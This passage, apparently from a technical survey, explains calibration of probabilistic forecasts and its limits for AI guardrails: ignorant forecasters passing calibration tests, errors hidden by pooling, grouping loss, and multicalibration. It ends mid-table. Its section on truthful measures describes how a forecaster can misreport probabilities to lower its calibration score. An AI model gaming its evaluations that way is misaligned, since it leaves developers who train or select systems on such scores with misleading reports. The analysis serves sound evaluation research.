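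The forecaster has to choose its forecasts partly at random. If its method is deterministic, the opponent can work out the next forecast and make it rain exactly when that forecast is 0.5 or less. Every forecast then misses by at least 0.5, so the ECE is at least 0.5, as Hu and Wu point out.

The simplest known method comes from Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose the forecaster uses only the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each number it keeps track of the error, which is the frequency of rain on days with that forecast minus the forecast itself. Each day it follows two rules:

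1. If some number has an error of exactly 0, or has never come up, state that number.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring numbers such that it has rained too often at the lower one (a positive error) and too rarely at the higher one (a negative error). State one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

Such neighbours always exist. The error at 0 cannot be negative and the error at 1 cannot be positive, so the sign has to change somewhere in between.

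Suppose it has rained on 36% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 38% of the days with a forecast of 0.4. The errors are +0.06 and −0.02, so the forecaster says 0.3 with probability 1/4 and 0.4 with probability 3/4. Rain would improve the record at 0.4 and worsen it at 0.3, and a dry day would do the reverse. The expected change in the squared errors depends mainly on the average of the old error times (outcome − forecast). If it rains, this average is

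1/4 × 0.06 × 0.7 − 3/4 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0015,

and if it stays dry, it is

−1/4 × 0.06 × 0.3 + 3/4 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.0015.

The opponent's choice does not affect this quantity, which is small because the two forecasts are only 0.1 apart. Foster and Hart prove that the expected ECE ends up no higher than half the spacing between the forecasts, or 0.05 here. A finer grid lowers this limit.

The method uses no information about the weather except the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it improves the past record instead of predicting tomorrow. They add that good calibration should not surprise anyone, since it is so easy to achieve. One of their examples is the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which gave 107,962 events a 10% chance, and 9% of them happened. They do not suggest that such forecasters use the method deliberately, and they note that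 people also judge them by their Brier scores.

### What "asymptotic" and "randomised" mean here

Hart explains the result with a short proof. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, it could state the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the grid, and the law of large numbers would keep its errors small. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to finite games with randomised strategies, then implies that a single randomised strategy does equally well against every opponent.

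The guarantee is asymptotic. It covers averages over a long run of days, and the forecast on any particular day can be far from the true probability. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected ECE of at most 1/N. That is a thousand days for an ECE of 0.1, a million for 0.01, and 8 billion for the 0.0005 required in the earlier guardrail example. Hart's bound on the ECE shrinks like T^(−0.333) after T days. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit improvement, but only to T^(−0.337). Hart cites a proof that no method can guarantee a rate better than T^(−0.472).

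The forecaster needs very little randomness. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, observes of a similar method that the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast". But the opponent must commit to rain or no rain before seeing that digit. This isn't required if the test uses smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts alike. Foster and Hart show that a deterministic method can drive this error to zero even if the opponent sees each forecast first, so an ignorant forecaster can pass that test too.

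The method needs the answer to each question before it forecasts the next, whereas the base-rate forecaster needs no feedback. A system that answers a fixed list of questions without feedback cannot use the method, so it is unlikely to explain a good score on an ordinary benchmark.

### Stricter tests

A tester could try to catch ignorant forecasters with a more demanding test, such as one that also checks the frequency of rain after two wet days in a row. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the research on this problem and calls it "strategic hypothesis testing". A test here is any rule that passes or fails a forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. A reasonable test should almost always pass a forecaster that states the true probabilities, whatever they are. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that calibration tests meet this condition in the long run.

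Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* that a forecaster with no knowledge can be likely to pass any test that does not reject the truth, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. The argument resembles Hart's. A forecaster who knew the process generating the outcomes could pass by stating the true probabilities, so a minimax theorem implies that a single randomised strategy can pass whatever the process is. In 2008 Shmaya extended the result to infinite sequences and to all Borel tests, which include practically any rule a tester could write down.

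Researchers have found ways around these results, all of which give the tester something extra. The results apply to tests that use only the forecasts actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, ask for the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including the forecasts it would have made if earlier outcomes had been different. The true theory passes their test with probability one, and no ignorant strategy can be sure of passing. The guarantee is only that an ignorant forecaster risks failing on some possible sequence, which may not be the one that occurs. A tester can get the extra information more easily from a computer program than from a human expert, by running the program on invented histories.

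A tester can also assume something about how the outcomes arise. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. A tester who knows that the process is exchangeable can reject forecasts that no such process would justify. Sandroni's argument then does not apply, because the test no longer has to pass the true forecasts for every conceivable process. Similar tests exist for processes that a forecaster could learn to predict from enough data. But the verdict depends on the assumption, which is hard to defend for a question that differs from all earlier ones.

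The tester can also bring in a second forecaster and run a cross-calibration test, which groups the questions by both forecasts at once. In the 1% example, there are 100 questions on which the constant forecaster gives 0.01 and the second forecaster gives 0.5. Half of the answers are yes, so the constant forecaster fails, although it has no calibration error when tested alone. Game theorists have proved that a false expert cannot manipulate such a test when a true expert takes it too. But someone has to supply the true expert, and there may not be one for a new kind of question.

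### Measures that reward misreporting

A forecaster that knows the true probabilities can often improve its calibration score by reporting different ones. This matters if developers use that score to train or select systems. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty, or close to it. Apart from proper scoring rules, none of the existing calibration measures examined in the paper was truthful.

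In their main example, events come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. A truthful forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 blocks, the number of heads will typically differ from 150 by about 7, which gives an ECE of about 0.008. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, it says 0.5 again for the second event, which it knows will not happen. If the coin lands tails, it says 0.5 for the third event, which it knows will happen. Exactly one of the two events given 0.5 in each block happens, so the ECE is 0. But the strategic forecaster's Brier score is worse, at 0.167, double the truthful forecaster's 0.083.

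This strategy requires the forecaster to see each outcome before its next forecast, but a simpler one works without feedback. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that a forecaster that replaces all its forecasts with their average never raises its measured error, whatever the answers are. The result covers ECE, its binned versions, smooth calibration error and distance from calibration. ECE can't rise because gaps in opposite directions cancel once all the forecasts are the same. If the 10,000 questions in the 1% example are a random sample, the constant forecaster will have a measured ECE of about 0.0008 on average and the more knowledgeable one about 0.0010, so the test wrongly ranks the constant forecaster higher.

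*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* shows that a forecaster can also gain by exaggerating its uncertainty when the measure is based on the payoffs of people who use the forecasts. Any reasonable measure with guarantees for decision makers must reward untruthful forecasts in some cases, because decisions can change abruptly at a threshold. Those cases require carefully chosen probabilities and largely disappear if the probabilities vary a little at random.

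Researchers have proposed two repairs. Haghtalab and colleagues compute smooth calibration error on a random half of the events. A forecaster that does not know which past errors will count cannot reliably cancel them, and truthful forecasts come within a constant factor of the best possible score. Hartline and colleagues give a measure that is exactly truthful for forecasts made all at once. It cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point and adds up forecast minus outcome on each side. It then adds the squares of the two sums, divides by the square of the number of questions and averages over all cuts. If the true probabilities are t_i, the variance of the outcomes contributes Σ t_i(1 − t_i) to the squared sums, wherever the cut falls. The forecasts cannot change this contribution, so merging them no longer helps. The usual squared calibration error instead divides each group's squared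 sum by the size of the group, so the contribution of chance grows with the number of groups.

A measure that is truthful in this sense does not reward a forecaster for hiding knowledge, but it barely rewards one for having it. On 10,000 questions drawn at random from the 1% example, the expected value of Hartline and colleagues' measure is 0.00000075 for the knowledgeable forecaster and 0.00000099 for the constant one. Both values shrink to zero as the test grows, as they should, because both forecasters are calibrated.

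### How far proper scores help

Knowledge does improve a forecaster's proper score. In the 1% example, the knowledgeable forecaster's Brier score is about 24% lower than the constant forecaster's, whether the test has ten thousand questions or ten million. Meteorologists call this percentage a skill score. It is 0 for a forecaster that always states the base rate, so it detects the lack of knowledge that ECE misses.

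The choice of proper score matters when probabilities are small. Suppose the true probability is 0.01 for every question and a forecaster gives 0.001, an error that could lead a guardrail to release answers it should block. The expected Brier score rises by 0.8%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998. The expected logarithmic score rises by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070, because the logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the two probabilities.

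Neither score shows how good the best possible forecast would be, because an unknown part of the penalty is due to chance. The 0.0075 in the 1% example might be the lowest score anyone could achieve. Or someone who understood the 100 questions at 0.5 better might be able to pick out the 50 whose answer is yes, which would lower the score to about 0.0050. The forecasts and answers would be the same in both cases. The part of the error that comes from giving such different questions the same forecast is called the grouping loss.

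Proper scores are also averages over the query distribution. If one question in 10,000 has a true risk of 0.3 and the forecaster assigns it 0.001, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.000009, less than a thousandth of the constant forecaster's score in the 1% example.

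## How can good average calibration hide errors on one kind of question?

A forecaster can be badly wrong about one kind of question and still have a low ECE. This happens when errors in the other direction cancel the mistakes, or when the questions are so rare that the mistakes hardly affect the average. Several studies from 2026 found such errors in AI systems, including one that detects harmful behaviour in other models.

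### Opposite errors behind the same forecast

In an example from *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 60% chance of having cancer, and 60% of them do have it. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If a is the share of people in the first subgroup, then

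a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.2 = 0.6,

so a is 0.5 and the subgroups are equally large. The forecast is 0.4 too low for half of the people and 0.4 too high for the other half, and the ECE is 0. A doctor who operates whenever the risk is above 70% would operate on nobody, although half of these people certainly have cancer.

The Brier score does include this error. As before, f is the forecast, C is the frequency of yes answers among all questions with the same forecast, t is the true probability and Y is the answer. Then

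E(f − Y)² = E(f − C)² + E(C − t)² + E[t(1 − t)].

The terms after the equals sign are, from left to right, the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which is due to chance. In the cancer example they are 0, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to a Brier score of 0.24.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives a short proof. The Brier score is E(f − t)² plus the irreducible loss, so only E(f − t)² has to be split. The difference f − t equals (f − C) + (C − t), where C is the average of t over questions with the same forecast. Among those questions, f − C is constant and C − t averages zero, so the cross term in the square also averages zero. This leaves E(f − C)² and E(C − t)², the grouping loss. Tasche credits Kull and Flach with the term "grouping loss", but notes that Murphy and Winkler had seen the problem by 1977. E(f − C)² is also the first term of Murphy's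 decomposition. The rest of that decomposition, uncertainty minus resolution, equals the grouping loss plus the irreducible loss, and a record of forecasts and answers is not enough to separate these two losses.

The grouping loss can be much larger than the calibration loss. In the first worked example, where the forecast of 0.1 covers a mixture of true probabilities of 0.02 and 0.80, the calibration loss is 0.0025 and the grouping loss is 0.0845, about 34 times as much.

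Tasche describes the grouping loss as an information gap, in which the features of a case contain information that the forecast does not use. Recalibration cannot close the gap because it only replaces one stated number with another. High accuracy does not rule out the gap either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy but gets every probability wrong. It outputs only 0.2 or 0.7, while the true probabilities vary but stay on the same side of 0.5 as the forecast.

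### Estimating the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They divide the questions in one bin into regions by their features and compute the frequency of yes answers in each region. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the frequency is 0.6 in one half of the bin and 0.8 in the other. The grouping loss is then at least the variance of these frequencies, which is 0.01. It may be higher, because true probabilities can also differ within a region.

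The raw estimate needs two corrections. The first is for chance differences between the regions' frequencies. With 50 questions in each region, this correction is about 0.002, which leaves 0.008. The second is needed because a bin mixes slightly different forecasts, whose frequencies would differ even without grouping loss, so the researchers subtract an estimate of that effect. To find good regions, they use a decision tree, which splits cases by their features. They build the tree with half of the answers and measure the frequencies on the other half. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the uncorrected estimate was far too high, and the corrected one was close to the true value once the regions were small enough.

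Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, where the forecast is the probability that the classifier's answer is right. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary test photographs. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, they found substantial grouping loss in most of the models, and recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated model, ConvNeXt Tiny, looked calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident on some of the images and underconfident on others. The two sets of images seemed to differ in realism or style.

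The pattern was similar for BART, a language model that judged whether a question belonged to a given topic. The estimator found grouping loss on five topics missing from BART's fine-tuning data, but no evidence of it on the five topics in that data. The missing topics are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the questions a system was tested on and those it gets later. The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so a low estimate on familiar questions is weaker evidence than a high one on unfamiliar questions. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later applied a similar tree to language models' confidence in their answers, and reports substantial grouping loss both in groups the researchers named and in groups the tree found.

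### Questions too rare to affect the average

Suppose one kind of question makes up a share m of the query distribution (its group mass), and the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on all other questions. At each stated probability, the overall gap is then the group's own gap times the group's share of the questions with that forecast. Averaging over all forecasts gives

ECE = m × (ECE within the group) ≤ m × (largest error within the group).

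If the forecaster is also miscalibrated on other questions, the group still adds at most this much to the ECE, and may lower it by cancelling other errors.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 questions concern a hazard. The forecaster gives each a 0.01 probability of harm, but the true probability is 0.5. These questions make up 0.001 of the total and their forecasts are off by 0.49, so they add at most 0.00049 to the expected calibration error (ECE). A guardrail that blocks answers with a forecast probability of harm above 0.05 would release all ten, and about five would cause harm.

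No test of this size would reveal the problem through the ECE. With 15 bins and evenly spread forecasts, the noise floor is about 0.012, or 25 times what the hazard questions add to the ECE. The noise is smallest if all 10,000 questions get the forecast 0.01 and share one bin, but it is still about 0.0008. In that case, the evaluator would expect 100 yes answers, give or take 10, and the hazard questions would add about 5. Proper scores are averages too, so they would also miss the problem.

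The same ten answers are strong evidence of miscalibration if the evaluator looks at them apart from the rest. If the forecast of 0.01 were right, the chance of five or more yes answers among ten questions would be about 1 in 40 million.

If no errors cancel, the ECE within a group is at most the pooled ECE divided by m, the group's share of all questions. For the hazard questions, where m is 0.001, the pooled ECE would have to be below 0.000001 to guarantee an ECE below 0.001. If errors can cancel, even a pooled ECE of zero does not rule out errors on these questions.

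A pooled score can also hide poor calibration on hard questions when most of the questions are easy. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.110 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and 0.632 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In a mixture with 99 GSM8K problems for every AIME problem, the pooled ECE would be at most 0.115. To keep easy domains from dominating, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) computes its scores within each of six domains and then averages them with equal weight.

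### Calibrated overall but not within a benchmark

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector whose task resembles the guardrail's. Jev is a commercial model that takes a text and a question about it and returns a probability instead of a written answer. Its developer, TypeSafe, trained it to be calibrated. The researchers gathered 7,193 test cases from 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). Small open models had produced the responses, and each benchmark's own scoring method determined whether the misbehaviour had occurred. On 31 of the benchmarks, Jev could answer a fixed-template yes-or-no question about whether the response showed the misbehaviour.

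Jev's ECE was 0.047 when these 31 benchmarks were pooled, but the median ECE within a single benchmark was 0.168. Some of the difference is noise, since each benchmark had a few hundred cases at most. To find out how much, the researchers kept Jev's probabilities and replaced the real answers with random ones drawn from those probabilities. The median ECE in these simulations was 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the real ECE was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Chance would produce only one or two such benchmarks.

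Jev ranked responses well. In a typical set of results, it gave a response with the misbehaviour a higher probability than one without it about 90% of the time. But its average probability for a set differed from the actual rate of misbehaviour by a median of 0.125. The average was too high in some sets and too low in others, so these errors nearly cancelled when the sets were pooled, giving an average probability of 0.344 against an actual rate of 0.362.

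The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.040 on jailbreaks to 0.546 on social bias. In the social bias cases, Jev gave an average probability of 0.351 when the actual rate was 0.897, and it was wrong on every one of the 10% of decisions it was most confident about. Part of this error came from the template question, which did not describe what the labels measured. Faulty labels do not explain the whole pattern, though, because six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels also had more calibration error than chance would explain.

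In Jev's defence, the right probability for an ambiguous response depends on how common the behaviour is in that benchmark, which a detector cannot know if it sees only one response at a time. When Guo and colleagues fitted the decision threshold on ten labelled cases from each benchmark, the median F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.706 to 0.793, although it fell slightly on the benchmarks with validated labels. A correction that used no labels lowered the score. A guardrail facing a new kind of hazard may not have even ten labelled cases for setting its threshold.

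Recalibrating on pooled data can improve the overall calibration score while making calibration worse for some groups. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, tested a small Chinese language model on about 300,000 multiple-choice decisions, before and after temperature scaling. Here, the scaling used a single factor to make all the model's probabilities less extreme.

| Domain | ECE before | ECE after |
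|---|---|---|
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 1.50% | 3.06% |
| All together | 1.07% | 0.28% |

After the change, the pooled ECE was lower than that of any single domain. The model was still overconfident on general questions but had become underconfident on medical and financial ones, so the errors cancelled in the pooled figure. Legal questions were only about 1.4% of the total, so their ECE of 4.03% could add at most 0.06 percentage points. All these errors are small, and every domain improved for a larger model in the same family.

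Lin and colleagues found a larger effect in their study of language models as agents. A pooled error of 0.125 was the average of two large errors with opposite signs. One correction fitted to all the data reduced the pooled error to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the errors at different points in a task remained.

### Why groups must not depend on the answers

Matta and colleagues give two arguments that good average calibration can hide errors on one kind of question. The sound one divides questions by topic, difficulty or domain. The other takes only the questions a model answered wrongly, where its accuracy is zero and any confidence above zero counts as calibration error. This is true of every forecaster, including one that always states the true probability, so it proves nothing about a particular forecaster. For example, if 100 questions each have a true probability of 0.3,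 about 30 of the answers will be yes, and a forecast of 0.3 will look 0.7 too low on those 30.

The sound version works because a forecaster that states true probabilities stays calibrated in any group defined by the questions alone. Membership in such a group depends only on the question, so it does not change the question's true probability. On average, a fraction p of the group's questions with true probability p will therefore have the answer yes. If the forecasts for the group are miscalibrated by more than chance explains, that is evidence that they differ from the true probabilities.

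Choosing cases by their outcome can make a bad forecaster look better than the best possible one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each with a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster predicted as well as anyone could. An "extremist" made the same forecasts but added 2.5 to each. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Among the highest 5% of observations, the first forecaster's was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. Someone who reviews guardrails only after disasters would likewise prefer one that always predicts disaster. Sorting cases by the forecast avoids the problem, according to Lerch and colleagues, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives evaluators the same advice.

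Published evaluations still sometimes group items by their true label. Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators in *Safety-Flag* and reports an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones for Llama-3.1-8B. The model was poorly calibrated overall, with a pooled ECE of 0.368, and it wrongly flagged 85% of benign content. But this split would make even a calibrated moderator look badly calibrated on benign items. If a moderator calls 100 posts harmful with 90% confidence and 90 of them are harmful, its calibration is perfect, yet its confidence is 0.1 too low on the harmful posts and 0.9 too high on the benign ones.

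The evaluator also has to choose the groups before looking at the answers. Anyone who has seen the answers to 10,000 questions, about 100 of which are yes, can pick ten questions that include five yes answers, so the figure of 1 in 40 million holds only for a group chosen in advance. Even an honest search through many groups will produce some false alarms. When Yan and Guo compared the accuracy of two of their models on 55 sources of questions, they warned that about three differences would look significant by chance. One solution is to search for groups in one half of the data and measure the error in the other, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues do. Difficulty is a borderline case, because an evaluator can name competition problems as a group beforehand but can identify "questions that this model gets wrong" only from the outcomes.

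An evaluator with a list of groups can require calibration within each of them, a requirement called multicalibration.

### When the pooled score is the right one

The pooled ECE is the right measure for someone who will face the same mix of questions as in the test and for whom errors are equally harmful on every kind of question. The guarantee that trusting the forecasts loses at most twice the ECE applies to this average. The pooled ECE also cannot exceed the weighted average of the ECEs within groups, so when it is high, at least one group must be at least as badly calibrated as the whole.

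Pooling also reduces noise. If an evaluator splits 10,000 questions into 31 equal groups and keeps 15 bins in each, the ECE that chance produces rises from about 0.012 to about 0.07. Hu uses the pooled ECE as the main measure because each benchmark in the study has only about 200 items. Lin and colleagues compared five versions of an agent's confidence. The errors within groups exceeded the pooled error by more than chance would explain only for the version recalibrated on pooled data.

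*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model whose ECE was 0.073 on 1,065 pooled items but 0.143 when averaged over question types. However, a type with 25 items would count as much in that average as one with 700, and with ten bins, chance alone could give 25 items an ECE of up to about 0.2. The signed gap, which is the average confidence minus the accuracy, is easier to interpret. The model's confidence was 0.05 too low on questions with three to five options and 0.22 too high on those with eleven or more. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting this gap for each group alongside the ECE. Chance errors can push the gap up or down, but they don't inflate it on average as they do the ECE, and its sign shows whether a guardrail would underestimate the risk.

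## Can calibration be guaranteed for every question, or for every group of questions?

Without assumptions about the world, no method can guarantee a correct probability for every question, because a question that comes up only once has no frequency to check against. Calibration within groups is realistic if someone can define the groups in advance and collect enough answers in each. Collecting enough answers for a rare group can require drawing millions of questions at random.

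### From the average to the single question

The possible guarantees differ in how finely they sort questions before comparing forecasts with answers. To put them on one scale, give each question a weight w of +1 or −1, and choose the weights to make the average of

w × (Y − f(X))

as large as possible, where f(X) is the forecast and Y is the answer. If the weight may depend only on the forecast, the maximum is the ECE. If it may depend on everything in the question, the maximum is the average distance between the forecast and the true probability t(X). Calibration within groups lies in between, because the weight may then depend on the forecast and on whether the question belongs to a named group.

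In one version of the first worked example, 100 of the 600 questions with a forecast of 0.1 have a true probability of 0.80 and the rest have 0.02. If those 100 questions concern a hazard, and the 400 questions with a forecast of 0.8 all have a true probability of 0.75, the ECE is 0.05, but the average distance between forecast and true probability is 0.13, and the error within the hazard group is 0.70. An evaluator who can recognise hazard questions can find the 0.70 from the answers, but cannot find the 0.13 if each question comes up only once and nothing is known about how the questions relate to each other.

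### Prediction sets that hold on average

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get a guarantee without assuming anything about how outcomes depend on the case at hand. It gives a set of possible outcomes that should contain the real one with, say, 95% probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version for predicting a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure:

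1. Fit any model to half of the past cases.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions miss in the other half.
3. Put an interval around each new prediction, just wide enough to have covered about 95% of those misses.

With 99 patients in the second half, the interval extends as far as the 95th smallest miss. If the next patient comes from the same population, their miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This works for any model, although a bad one produces wide intervals.

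The 95% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older ones. The average guarantee is weaker still for rare events. If 1% of answers cause harm, a method that always outputs the set "no harm" is right 99% of the time, so it meets the 95% requirement even though it misses every harmful answer.

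A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which means a 95% chance of being right for every individual case. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that this is impossible in any useful form. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution of the data must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every case that has no chance of repeating. The data contain no outcomes for such a case, so they cannot show whether its outcome resembles those of similar cases, and the interval has to allow for any value. When the outcome is yes or no, the prediction set must contain "yes" at least 95% of the time and "no" at least 95% of the time.

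Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, which is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Raising the overall coverage enough can achieve this. If the intervals miss in at most 0.05 × δ of all cases, a group of size δ still has 95% coverage even if every miss falls inside it. For δ = 0.1, this means using 99.5% intervals for everyone. They proved that no method can do much better. For δ = 0.0001, the intervals would need 99.9995% coverage, and the recipe above would need about 200,000 cases in its second half to give a finite interval.

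This requirement is so hard to meet because it covers every large enough group, including arbitrary collections of unrelated patients. It is much easier to meet for a short list of groups that do not overlap, since one can run the recipe separately in each. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, show that most of the proposed compromises keep a weighted average of the miss rate below 5% for every weighting in some chosen class. If the class includes all weightings, the result is the guarantee for individual cases, which is impossible. A smaller class gives a weaker guarantee that may be achievable.

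### Why unrepeated questions hide their true probabilities

A guardrail needs the probability of harm, so a set of possible answers is of little use. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether a method could give an interval that contains the true probability for 95% of questions, whatever distribution the questions and answers come from. This is weaker than a guarantee for each question, because the 95% is an average over questions, but the answer is still mostly negative.

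The obstacle is the pair of indistinguishable worlds that Chatterjee and Barber used against estimators of calibration error. In one world every answer is a coin toss, with a true probability of 0.5, and in the other every answer is fixed, with a true probability of 0 or 1. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) makes the same observation about forecasters that use randomness. If no question appears twice, flipping a coin when the question arrives cannot be distinguished from flipping it in advance.

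An interval method that has to work in both worlds gets the same data in both. In the world of fixed answers, its interval must contain the answer, 0 or 1, for 95% of questions. It will therefore also contain the answer 95% of the time in the world of coin tosses, although the only correct probability there is 0.5. Barber proves that the average length of the interval in that world is at least 0.95, however many answers the method has seen. The best it can do is give the whole range from 0 to 1 for 95% of questions and an empty interval for the rest. Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, prove a parallel result for medians: an interval that contains the median outcome 95% of the time must contain the outcome itself at least as often.

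Barber's formula also covers smaller probabilities. Suppose every question has the same true probability t, which is at most 0.5, and the interval may miss for a share a of questions, where a is below 0.5. The average length is then at least

1 − a/(2t) if a < t, and t/(2a) if a ≥ t.

| True probability of every question | Smallest possible average length at 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
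| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 |

The last two intervals are short, but they are ten times as long as the probability they are meant to measure. There is a simple reason for this. If 1% of all answers are yes, then at most 5% of the questions can have a true probability above 0.2, because otherwise more than 1% of the answers would be yes. The interval from 0 to 0.2 therefore contains the true probability for at least 95% of questions. Without repeated questions, more data cannot rule out the possibility that 5% of the questions have a probability of 0.2 and the rest have a probability of 0.

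Suppose a guardrail assigns a risk of 0.001 to a set of answers, and an evaluator knows that exactly 0.1% of them cause harm. 1% of those answers could still have a risk of 0.1, a hundred times the stated risk, if the others are harmless.

Repeated questions help distinguish random answers from fixed ones if each repetition has an independent outcome. Two answers to the same question disagree half the time if they are coin tosses and never if they are fixed. But repetitions are rare at first when there are many possible questions. With a million equally likely questions, it takes about 1,200 draws to have an even chance of a repetition (the birthday paradox), and the number of draws grows with the square root of the number of questions. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) uses this to show that with k possible answers instead of two, even testing average calibration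 can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with k. Repetition does not help with a one-off event, because there is only one outcome even if a thousand users ask whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

### What smoothness assumptions buy back

The impossibility results apply when the true probability can jump arbitrarily from one question to the next. If similar questions have similar true probabilities, answers to a question's neighbours can stand in for repetitions of the question. Barber lists how fast the average error then falls as the number of answers, n, grows. If the probability cannot change faster than some fixed rate, averaging over the nearest neighbours gives an error of about n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features that describe a question. Under a stronger smoothness assumption, the error is about n^(−2/(4+d)). If the probability follows a known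 formula with d unknown coefficients, as in logistic regression, the error is about √(d/n).

The table shows roughly how many answers this takes, leaving out the constants in the formulas.

| Assumption | Answers for an error of 0.1 | Answers for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited rate of change, 1 feature | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| Limited rate of change, 10 features | 10^12 | 10^36 |
| Stronger smoothness, 10 features | 10^7 | 10^21 |
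| Known formula, 10 features | 1,000 | 10 million |

Ten is a small number of features for a question in ordinary language. Barber notes that d can be replaced by a smaller number if the questions vary in only a few directions, which may be true of text once a neural network has turned it into numbers. The assumption is still risky for a guardrail, because replacing the name of one chemical with another can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. A network that has never learned the difference may give the two requests nearly the same numbers, so that they count as similar.

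Data cannot show whether the assumption is true, since the two worlds above produce the same data and only one is smooth. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) concludes more generally that an error rate does not justify confidence in the resulting interval unless someone can verify the assumptions behind the rate. Barber also recounts an older result that a method that assumes little smoothness as a precaution cannot also shorten its interval at a given point when the data look smoother.

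### Multicalibration

The alternative is to give up on single questions and require calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Their example is a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts can be calibrated for the community as a whole even though its creditworthy members cannot get loans. If the forecasts must also be calibrated among the creditworthy members, the lender has to tell them apart from the others.

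For a collection of groups C and a tolerance α, multicalibration requires that

| E[ Y − v | X in S, f(X) = v ] | ≤ α for every group S in C and every forecast value v.

Among the questions in each group that get the forecast v, the frequency of yes answers must be within α of v. The formal definition lets the forecaster fail on a share α of each group, because some forecast values come up too rarely to check. Groups can overlap, and a collection can contain millions of them. If one group consists of the hazard questions in the first worked example, a forecast of 0.1 for all of them is no longer acceptable, so the requirement also limits the grouping loss. If every question were also its own group, multicalibration would require the true probability for each one, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unattainable from a small sample.

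Recalibrating each group separately does not work when groups overlap, because a question in two groups would get two forecasts. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead makes one correction at a time:

1. Start with a forecast of 0.5 for every question, or with the forecasts of an existing model.
2. Search for a group and a forecast level at which the average forecast and the frequency of yes answers differ by more than the tolerance.
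3. Shift all the forecasts in that group at that level by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

The next table applies this to the 1,000 questions from the first worked example, with a tolerance of 0.02 and two groups, "all questions" and "hazard questions".

| Group | Current forecast | Questions | Frequency of yes | New forecast | Fall in Brier score |
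|---|---|---|---|---|---|
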